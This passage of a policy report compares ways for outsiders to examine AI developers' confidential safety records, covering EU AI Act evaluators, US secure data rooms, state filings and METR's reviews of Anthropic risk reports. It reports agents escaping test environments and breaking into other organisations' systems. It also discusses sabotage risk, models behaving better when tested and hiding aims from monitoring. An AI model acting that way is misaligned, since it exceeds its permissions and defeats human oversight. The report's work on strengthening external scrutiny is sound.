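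The Commission did not adopt the timetable or the waiting period. It requires each expert to declare interests on the same terms as panel members, which should reveal many of the ties Uuk lists, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the declarations of experts from outside the panel. The Commission could, for example, appoint METR, but it would have to weigh METR's agreements with the companies whose models METR has tested.

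Uuk also recommended explicit access to versions of a model without safeguards, and enough time for difficult tests. The final text mentions neither, although it entitles the Commission to every element of the model that the evaluation needs. He also asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation's findings, and to let civil society groups and independent researchers submit evidence during enforcement cases. The regulation provides for neither, so the public may never learn that an evaluation took place.

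### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also bring in outside evaluators themselves. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to the code and that Meta declined.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, alongside the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip them if it looked early enough and found no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators qualify if they know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial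 secrets.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also see the model's reasoning if it writes this out before answering. Developers publish the criteria they use to assess applications for this access. This is the closest the EU's AI rules come to a procedure that an ordinary researcher can start, but researchers apply to the company they want to study, and no authority decides the matter if the company refuses.

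These evaluators get access to the model and the information they need to test it, but they have no right to the developer's own test records. They may not get the weights either, because the code allows developers to offer an API, testing on their premises or secure hardware instead. BSA cited this as a reason for the Commission to accept more limited access too. However, the code describes what a company offers to evaluators it has accepted, and an investigator who suspects that company of hiding something may need more.

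Developers that sign the code may not sue evaluators who act in good faith, or cut off their access, because of their tests or what they publish. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's published procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would seriously increase the risk. The protection covers only evaluators to whom a developer has given access under the code, not everyone who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account. Researchers who study online platforms, some of whom have faced lawsuits, would welcome a similar promise.

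### Who asks, who reads and who publishes

| | Vetted researcher, DSA Article 40(4) | Appointed expert, AI Act Article 92 | External evaluator, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The researcher | The AI Office, sometimes after a panel alert | The developer, or after release an evaluator who applies to it |
| Who picks the question | The researcher, within the DSA's systemic risks | The Commission | The developer and the evaluator |
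| Who sees the model report | Not covered; access to a platform's unredacted risk assessment is uncertain | The AI Office, and the expert if the office shares it | The AI Office; the evaluator has no right to it |
| Who may publish | The researcher, who must publish the results | No rule requires publication, and the expert must protect confidential information | The evaluator, after a possible delay |

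An appointed expert can get access to far more than a vetted researcher can, including model weights that no university could safely hold. She also avoids the DSA's necessity problem, because the AI Office already has the model report and knows what to ask for. But the office chooses the subject she examines. If it is focused on cyberattacks, nobody outside it can use Article 92 to find out whether a developer's tests for biological risk were any good.

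Publication is the other large difference. If the security specialist in the invented case raised the score from 18 to 27, her report would go to the Commission. Other scientists couldn't check her methods, and customers would hear about the result only if the Commission chose to announce it or took action against the developer. The scientific panel is somewhat more open, because its secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

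The 2026 regulation does give one group of outsiders access to unredacted files. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the law, the developer can hire outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's file in full, including confidential documents from other companies. The Commission must know their names in advance. They may not pass the contents on, even to the developer, and must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold particular documents, and it can make the experts read the file on its premises.

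CCIA Europe considers these safeguards too weak. The developer also needs the file to defend itself, which is a different purpose from research. Still, the Commission evidently believes that named outsiders can read an AI company's secrets under binding terms without leaking them. If it denied access to vetted scientists bound by the same terms, it would have to explain why they pose a greater risk than a consultant working for a rival.

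### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose role includes helping to test models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also announced a confidential tool that lets people who work with AI providers report violations.

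On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

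The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

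The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two Members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories complain that the strictest rules rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify well enough.

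By early December the Commission had apparently not yet demanded access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Citing Bloomberg, she reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission could also order an evaluation without opening proceedings. The scientific panel's secretariat isn't expressly required to publish qualified alerts, so the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

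The two cases may also settle how far the Act applies to a developer's internal research. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc's report mentions that regulators could possibly get around this exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If they are right, the AI Office may struggle to demand records about models that a developer is still testing.

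## US government data rooms and the safety filings held by states

Article 40 makes a company hand over data, whereas US federal statistical agencies already hold confidential records on people and firms and admit outside researchers to study them. California and New York are in a similar position with AI, because both require developers to send them some safety filings in confidence. A state that wanted academics to read those filings could borrow the federal rules on who gets in, where they work and what they may take out.

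### Applying for confidential data

Sixteen statistical agencies and units take part in the federal system, including the Census Bureau and the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each used to have its own application procedure, but in 2018 Congress told them to adopt a single one. The U.S. Code's *Presumption of accessibility for statistical agencies and units* and the sections that follow it require a common form, common criteria, time limits and an appeals process. The White House budget office set out the details in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (Young, 2022). Researchers apply through one online portal, which moved to a National Science Foundation (NSF) website in June 2026.

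The portal lists more than 1,500 confidential datasets. *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) gives the example of a federal study of feedlots, whose entry shows the years covered, the smallest geographic unit, the sensitivity level, how researchers get access and whether foreigners may apply. DSA applicants, by contrast, have had to justify requests for data that platforms describe vaguely or not at all.

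A hypothetical economist in Ohio wants to know what happens to wages at small factories when a large competitor opens nearby. Public figures give only county averages, so she asks the Census Bureau for its records on individual factories. She describes her method, explains why the public figures aren't enough, and lists the tables she expects to publish.

Reviewers apply the six criteria in NSF's *SAP Standard Review Criteria*. The project must have a statistical purpose, meaning that it describes groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. It must respect any promise the agency made to those who supplied the data. The economist must show that she needs confidential data, and must be able to present her results without identifying individual factories. The project must be feasible for her and for the agency's staff. Finally, the agency can refuse a project that might damage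 public trust, for instance by making firms less willing to supply data. The Census Bureau also requires that the research benefit its programmes.

The agency can approve the application, reject it or send it back for changes. It has 12 weeks to decide, or 24 if the project needs data from several agencies, not counting the time the applicant spends on revisions. It can extend the deadline by six weeks if it gives a written reason. A rejected applicant has 30 days to appeal to three senior officials of the same agency, who can overturn the decision only if they all agree. The appeal can include new information but can't change the project.

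### Sworn researchers and secure rooms

After approval, the economist still needs clearance. The federal rules set four levels, and direct access to confidential data starts at the second, which requires an identity check, training and a signed agreement. The third and fourth add background investigations of increasing depth. Researchers cleared by one agency used to face another investigation at the next, but agencies now accept each other's investigations if they are still active. Pierri and colleagues proposed something similar for the EU, with standard safeguards for each level of sensitivity.

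The economist will work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a Census Bureau facility at a partner institution such as a university. According to NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026), she must pass a background investigation and obtain "Special Sworn Status", which requires her to protect the data as the bureau's staff do. She must also have lived in the United States for three of the last five years. Four agencies require citizenship for at least some of their data, and most don't allow access from abroad.

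The researcher legally becomes an "agent" of the bureau and does statistical work under its supervision. Agents who wilfully disclose data without authority face the same penalties as staff. The statute makes this a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Under Article 40, the only sanction a coordinator can impose on a researcher is to end their access.

Working conditions vary by agency. The National Center for Health Statistics has its own rooms, open by appointment, where the computers have no internet connection and visitors may not bring electronic devices. Some of the Census Bureau's centres may offer a secure remote desktop. The IRS can issue researchers a government laptop, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis lets people with a security clearance work from home. Remote access saves researchers the journey, but nobody can stop them from photographing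 their screens. That risk may be acceptable for payroll figures, but it is much less so for a transcript containing an AI model's instructions for making a pathogen.

### Checking what leaves the room

Researchers can't freely take results out of the data rooms. At the National Center for Health Statistics' rooms, an analyst reviews all materials and output. For every project in the federal system, researchers must satisfy the relevant agency that their results won't identify anyone.

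Suppose her draft has a row for a county with only two factories and a combined payroll of $9 million. The owner of one factory knows he paid $6 million, so he can work out that his rival paid $3 million. The reviewer would tell her to drop the row or merge the county with its neighbour. If she merged them, the reviewer would also have to check her other tables, because anyone with the combined total and one county's figure could work out the other's.

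Agencies seem to treat checking researchers' output as the last thing to cut. The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing new applications in 2025 because it lacked staff, but it kept checking the output of existing projects.

The check protects the identities of people and firms, not their reputations. If the economist finds that large factories push wages down across the state, the finding may annoy their owners, but that is not grounds for withholding the table. An agency worried about how firms will react would have to raise that concern earlier, under the criterion on public trust.

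### Applications, approvals and interruptions

Researchers filed 317 applications in 2025 through the portal run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), according to its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application for one agency's data, against a limit of 84. Applications involving several agencies took an average of 129 days, against a limit of 168. The limits don't cover background investigations, training or a possible waiting list, so the full wait for data is longer.

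Researchers filed 1,191 applications between the portal's launch in December 2022 and the end of 2025. By September 2024, agencies had approved 76 per cent and refused 24 per cent, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The EU's coordinators approved no applications in almost eleven months.

The comparison somewhat favors the US agencies, which had run secure rooms for many years before the portal opened. They own the data and make the decision, so no company can ask for an amendment or mediation. They must also help applicants fix a weak proposal where they can. Still, the figures show that close vetting can produce approvals within a few months.

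Applications take longer when a dataset includes records from a state government or another body that must also approve each project. Since the launch, these applications have taken an average of 196 days, compared with 75 for those that a single agency could decide alone. The projects may be harder in other ways, but the gap suggests that letting an AI developer approve each reader of its files could also slow access.

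The government can also close its own data rooms. Four of the sixteen agencies paused or restricted applications in 2025, mostly because they lacked staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its datasets and cancelled most of the projects already using the suspended ones. The remaining six account for about 80 per cent of its applications. A hiring freeze at the IRS left projects it had approved in 2024 on hold. Applications to the whole system fell more than a quarter below the average of the previous two years. In June 2026, the IRS and the education statistics centre were still not accepting new applications.

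Outsiders can follow most of this because the law requires the system to publish every application, its status and the decision, whereas EU coordinators publish only the requests they grant. Once an applicant has lost an appeal or let the deadline pass, the public record of the refusal must identify the criteria the project failed. The record of an approved project gives its title, a summary and the researchers' names. One NSF record shows a request, received on 22 March 2026, to use the education centre's data on college students for a 36-month project, so anyone can see that a researcher has applied to an agency that isn't reviewing applications.

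### What California and New York receive

The two states receive far less than a federal statistical agency does. Developers must send them the summaries of internal-use risk and reports of critical safety incidents. In California, these incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. They also include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

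The table shows who may read these filings. It draws on the California Legislature's text of SB 53 and the section of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate published as *Reporting* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
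| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Who may read the summaries inside the office | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorised to know |
| Who else may receive the summaries | The law names nobody | Other governmental entities |
| Who else may receive incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
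| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly report to elected officials | Anonymised, aggregated incident information, from 2027 | The same, from 2028, plus anything else the office considers relevant to safety |

Neither law names researchers as recipients. In California, even other parts of government may have trouble getting the risk summaries, because SB 53 lets the state share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not extend that power to the summaries.

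A professor at a state university would have only a weak argument that her employer is a "governmental entity" under New York's law or an "appropriate" agency under California's. When New York's office shares a filing, it must consider factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. Both laws require or allow officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets and security. None of the factors in either law suggests that legislators had academic research in mind.

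An office could more plausibly hire the professor. Both laws limit access to the summaries to "personnel", and a temporary consultant with a confidentiality agreement might qualify, much as a federal agency makes a researcher its agent. But she would work on the office's question, like an expert the European Commission appoints under the AI Act, and neither state law gives her a right to publish her findings.

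### What a legislature would have to add

To copy the federal system, a state would first need to hold more detailed records. Economists admitted to a federal data room can see the records behind published averages. A researcher admitted to California's files could compare summaries across quarters or companies, but would still have to ask the companies for the tests behind them.

New York could collect more without a new statute. The act lets the office consider further reporting requirements through rulemaking, including a requirement that developers send in their safety frameworks. The original act would have given the state access to unredacted safety protocols, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a further duty to submit a summary of a yearly independent audit. The test transcripts would still have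 stayed with the company. To let researchers see them, a legislature would have to require developers to deposit the transcripts with the state or open a secure room of their own.

The law would then have to name researchers as permitted readers and assign someone to vet them. Judging research proposals would be new work for California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator. The legislature would also need to set a penalty for leaks and extend the public-records exemption to the researchers' notes and copies. New York already exempts reports that its office forwards to another part of government.

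A harder choice is whether states may use researchers' findings for enforcement. Federal law prevents agencies from using data collected for statistics to regulate or prosecute the firm that supplied them, which gives firms less reason to distort their answers. AI developers, however, file with the state so that it can supervise them. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A researcher who found that a summary contradicted the tests behind it might have found such a violation.

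The legislature would have to specify whether a researcher who finds an apparent violation in a filing may report it. If she may, developers will treat every researcher as a possible investigator and have their lawyers review each filing with that in mind. A ban on reporting would stop an independent expert from disclosing the most important thing she found in the state's files. The ban seems worse, because developers already write these filings for an authority that can punish them.

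New York's act, in its section on large frontier developer disclosure, requires these companies to share the cost of administering the law. If the legislature added a research room to the act, the same charge could pay for it, which might protect it from the kind of staff shortages that interrupted the federal system.

### The small-number problem

The federal design fails for large AI developers because researchers may publish only results that don't identify a company. An economist studying factories in general loses little by hiding one factory among thousands. But there are only a handful of large AI developers, and New York will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements, so it is hard to hide which one a result describes.

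Averages offer little protection in such a small group. Suppose five developers run the 40-network hacking test on their models with the safeguards off. Four have published their scores of 18, 12, 20 and 15, and the fifth has given its score only to the state. A researcher then reports that the average of all five is 18. A federal reviewer would have blocked that average, because any reader can use it to work out the fifth score. Five times 18 is 90, and the four public scores add up to 65, so the fifth model fetched the file from 25 networks, as many as the human professionals did.

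The states' own yearly reports will run into the same difficulty. If newspapers have covered a serious incident at one developer, readers can identify that developer from an anonymised report that lists one incident. To keep developers anonymous, an office may have to describe its few incidents so vaguely that legislators learn almost nothing.

Researchers could still answer some questions under the federal rule. Six developers filing every quarter would produce 72 summaries in three years, and a researcher could count how many describe a model that got around its monitoring. The count would help a legislator judge whether the problem is growing. But if most of the summaries describing such a model came from one company, a reviewer might refuse to release even the count.

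Most of what outsiders want to know concerns specific companies, such as whether a particular developer's tests support its decision to release a particular model. A project to answer that question would fail the first federal criterion because it sets out to identify an organisation, however carefully its tables were prepared. An anonymous finding, such as "one developer's tests were unsound", would cast suspicion on every company and give customers nothing to act on.

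A state could keep the sworn researchers, the locked room and the published decisions, but change what the output check protects. The reviewer would let the researcher name the developer, and would look for details that could help someone cause harm, defeat a safeguard or copy a product. In the invented case at the start, the researcher who finds that six failed runs were not fair tests could publish the developer's name and the corrected score of 53 per cent, but not the commands the model used to break into a network, if an attacker could reuse them.

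That check needs more judgement than the one it replaces. A reviewer can count how many factories contributed to a figure, but only a biologist or a security specialist can tell whether a paragraph about a failed safeguard would help an attacker, and two specialists may disagree. The developer will want to comment before publication, and will be tempted to call an embarrassing passage a trade secret. The law would therefore have to let the state decide and set a deadline, because otherwise the model could be off the market before the review of a finding is complete.

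## Outside reviewers who read unredacted AI risk reports by agreement

No AI law gives independent researchers a right to compare a developer's public risk report with the private version, but METR has made this comparison at Anthropic's invitation. It published three reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The first report covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model with bad aims acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the unredacted report on 20 August 2025, with the planned redactions marked. The team also read a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from tests for misbehaviour,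 and the internal evidence that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. They could question Anthropic staff on calls and in a shared Slack channel.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written. Anthropic agreed and let METR contact staff privately, though METR had spoken to only one employee by the time it published.

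The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A researcher with a fixed set of files and nobody to question would probably have missed the mistake.

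Anthropic read the review before publication because it had a non-disclosure agreement with METR. It changed nothing, and METR understood the check as a way to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. In its two 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication altogether. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic didn't use the veto. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

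### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment on what kind of material the company had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions in the first report were small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data, and METR found them justified. But METR's conclusions relied partly on redacted estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared such an estimate but did not give the figure.

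The second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the commercial reasons for four of them. The reviewers thought the fifth, which Anthropic had labelled a matter of public safety, also concerned operational security. They added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

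This judgement covered only text that Anthropic had cut from the report. Anthropic also told METR many things in private messages that had never been in the report, and METR didn't assess whether they should have been. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's high score on that test, and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the company's other experiments. Readers know about this because METR wrote a longer review instead of just stating that all five redactions were reasonable.

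### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

| Subject of the report | Review published | Time from official start | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | 10 weeks | Risk is low, but the tests could miss bad behaviour that needs no written reasoning |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 4 weeks | Risk is very low but not negligible; the evidence has major weaknesses |
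| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 9 weeks | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish this |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but in 2026 it relied increasingly on evidence from outside the reports. In the second review, it worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model very probably could not hide bad aims from the company's assessment.

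The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is the most critical. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer.

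Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR could tell the answer was missing because it had the list of questions and Anthropic's account of the follow-up conversations.

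METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the risk report alone.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review. One assessed Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other took account of Anthropic's corrections. After Anthropic revised the second report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier version, because otherwise a developer could correct its mistakes during the review and appear never to have made them.

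### When Anthropic must invite a reviewer

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model capable enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. Its chief executive, safety officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from management) can find that the redactions are that extensive.

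The Trust can also request a review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added both powers in April. Under the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company only had to consult the Trust about its choice of reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 risk report.

In a formal review, Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody on the review may have a relative or partner there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

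These terms do not allow a general veto, yet Anthropic had one over METR's March and May reviews, which were published after the policy took effect. That wasn't necessarily a breach, since the policy did not require those reviews and METR described them as part of a pilot. But METR's experience so far doesn't show how Anthropic will behave when a review is compulsory and the findings are bad.

### Evaluators inside the company

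A reviewer of a risk report starts from what the company has written, whereas in an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had hacked Hugging Face.

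The OpenAI investigation grew from two planned days on site to six. The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. This analysis cost roughly $400,000. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or continue indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues prefer indefinite assessments because developers change their systems so often that findings soon go out of date. There are precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest having the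 evaluators' colleagues from outside the company check their findings periodically.

Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They could test internal systems, interview employees, and read documents such as incident logs, test transcripts and unredacted model reports. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Under Article 40 of the DSA, by contrast, researchers must first prove that they need each kind of data.

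In return, evaluators would accept close control over the information they take away. The agreement could require background checks, company laptops and activity logs. It could also restrict copies taken off site and set rules for storing and deleting notes. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. The developer would promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and the agreement would preserve their rights as whistleblowers.

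Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. The table applies them to the invented hacking test, assuming evaluators discover the six crashed runs.

| Level of disclosure | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that evaluators had visited |
| A statement that the review occurred | Who reviewed which company, why and when |
| A summary report | The test understated the model's ability, and the evaluators recommend a rerun |
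| A detailed report | Six runs crashed, the corrected score is 53 per cent, and how the evaluators found out |

They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. An agreement could also include an exit clause letting the developer block the findings but not hide that the review took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company could then withhold the findings the public most needed to see.

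Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits on redaction with those he proposes. Under his proposal, a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

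The two halves of that rule can conflict. A developer could lose customers if people learned that its model had failed a safety test, so it could call the result commercially sensitive as well as unfavourable. Who settles such disputes is therefore as important as the list of permitted reasons. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

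Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted less control. They gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and let METR publish without their approval. METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where something is missing.

### Auditors who vouch for the redactions

Brundage and colleagues want these arrangements to develop into a regular profession of AI auditing. Auditors would read a developer's unredacted material and attest that the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

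The value of such an attestation depends on how much the auditor can verify. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. However, the methods needed for the third and fourth levels don't exist yet.

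In its first review, METR agreed that Anthropic was right to redact its estimates of computing power, but it couldn't directly verify the estimates. An auditor in the same position could honestly attest that a hidden number was a trade secret without knowing whether it was correct.

The proposal includes several safeguards to stop auditors from favouring their clients. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could become auditors. Those organisations would benefit from the scheme, though their staff also know better than most people what access an auditor needs.

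Auditors could choose their own measures and widen an audit when they found a problem, but their main task would still be to verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

A linguist studying whether models refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili than in English would need comparable test records from several developers. If none of the developers had made any claim about Swahili, auditors examining each company might never consider the question. Experts appointed by the European Commission are similarly limited, because the Commission sets their task. The linguist would also publish her method so that other scientists could challenge it, whereas an auditor mainly offers a professional judgement that readers have to trust.

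### Meta's 2020 election study

The best-known test of research by invitation comes from social media. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 that worked with the company's researchers.

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over what their papers said. They registered their research plans in advance so that neither side could change the research questions unnoticed after seeing the results. Meta's staff handled the raw user data.

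Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual algorithm. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, with more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

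In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed its usual algorithm during the experiment, introducing emergency measures around the election to make unreliable news less visible. They estimated that users' views of such news had fallen by at least 24 per cent.

Suppose four in every hundred posts are unreliable under Facebook's ordinary algorithm, three under the emergency version, and four in the chronological feed. Researchers who compared the algorithm with the chronological feed during the emergency would conclude that Facebook's algorithm reduces exposure to unreliable news, although in a normal month it makes no difference.

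The researchers stood by their results, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might produce different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a weaker one of anyone who cited it as evidence about Facebook in ordinary times, as Meta had a clear interest in people doing.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but in *Science* in 2023 he advised against using the collaboration as a model because the academics had "independence by permission". They could only ask about what they knew existed, and the company had little reason to tell them about the rest.

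AI evaluators could face the same problem. A developer that knew they were coming for three weeks in March could tighten its safeguards for those weeks, and an accurate report on March would mislead readers about June. Continuous access or unannounced visits would make it harder to prepare in this way. A right to request older records would also help, because the evaluators could compare March with the months before it.

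### Access that depends on the company's consent

Voluntary access has been much faster than vetted access under the DSA. METR's reviews took four to ten weeks from their official start. That does not include the time METR and Anthropic had already spent building a working relationship, which a new reviewer would also need.

Review by agreement can also be more thorough. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the second report and sometimes went back several times for a better answer. Staff are likely to speak more openly to a reviewer the company trusts than to one who has obtained a legal order against it. A company that prepares records for an outsider may also discover its own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, and reported three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026,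 it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case.

The company decides whether and when to invite reviewers. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a good result. METR's three reviews all concern Anthropic, so they can't show whether a developer that never invites reviewers writes worse reports.

A company can also end access, or give it to one outsider and not another. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The institute, a government body, had tested earlier models but had no right to test this one.

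What an outside review covers depends on the reviewer's expertise as well as the company's consent. METR's third review covered only automated research. The risk report it reviewed also had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review, and METR acknowledged that it lacked expertise in those fields. A university biologist could fill that gap, but Anthropic's policy gives her no way to apply for access.

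## Proposals for a researcher access scheme for AI, and how they stand up

Since 2023, several groups have proposed schemes that would let outside researchers apply to examine AI systems. The proposals differ on who should decide on applications. Most would let researchers test a model or read its usage logs, but not see the company's safety records.

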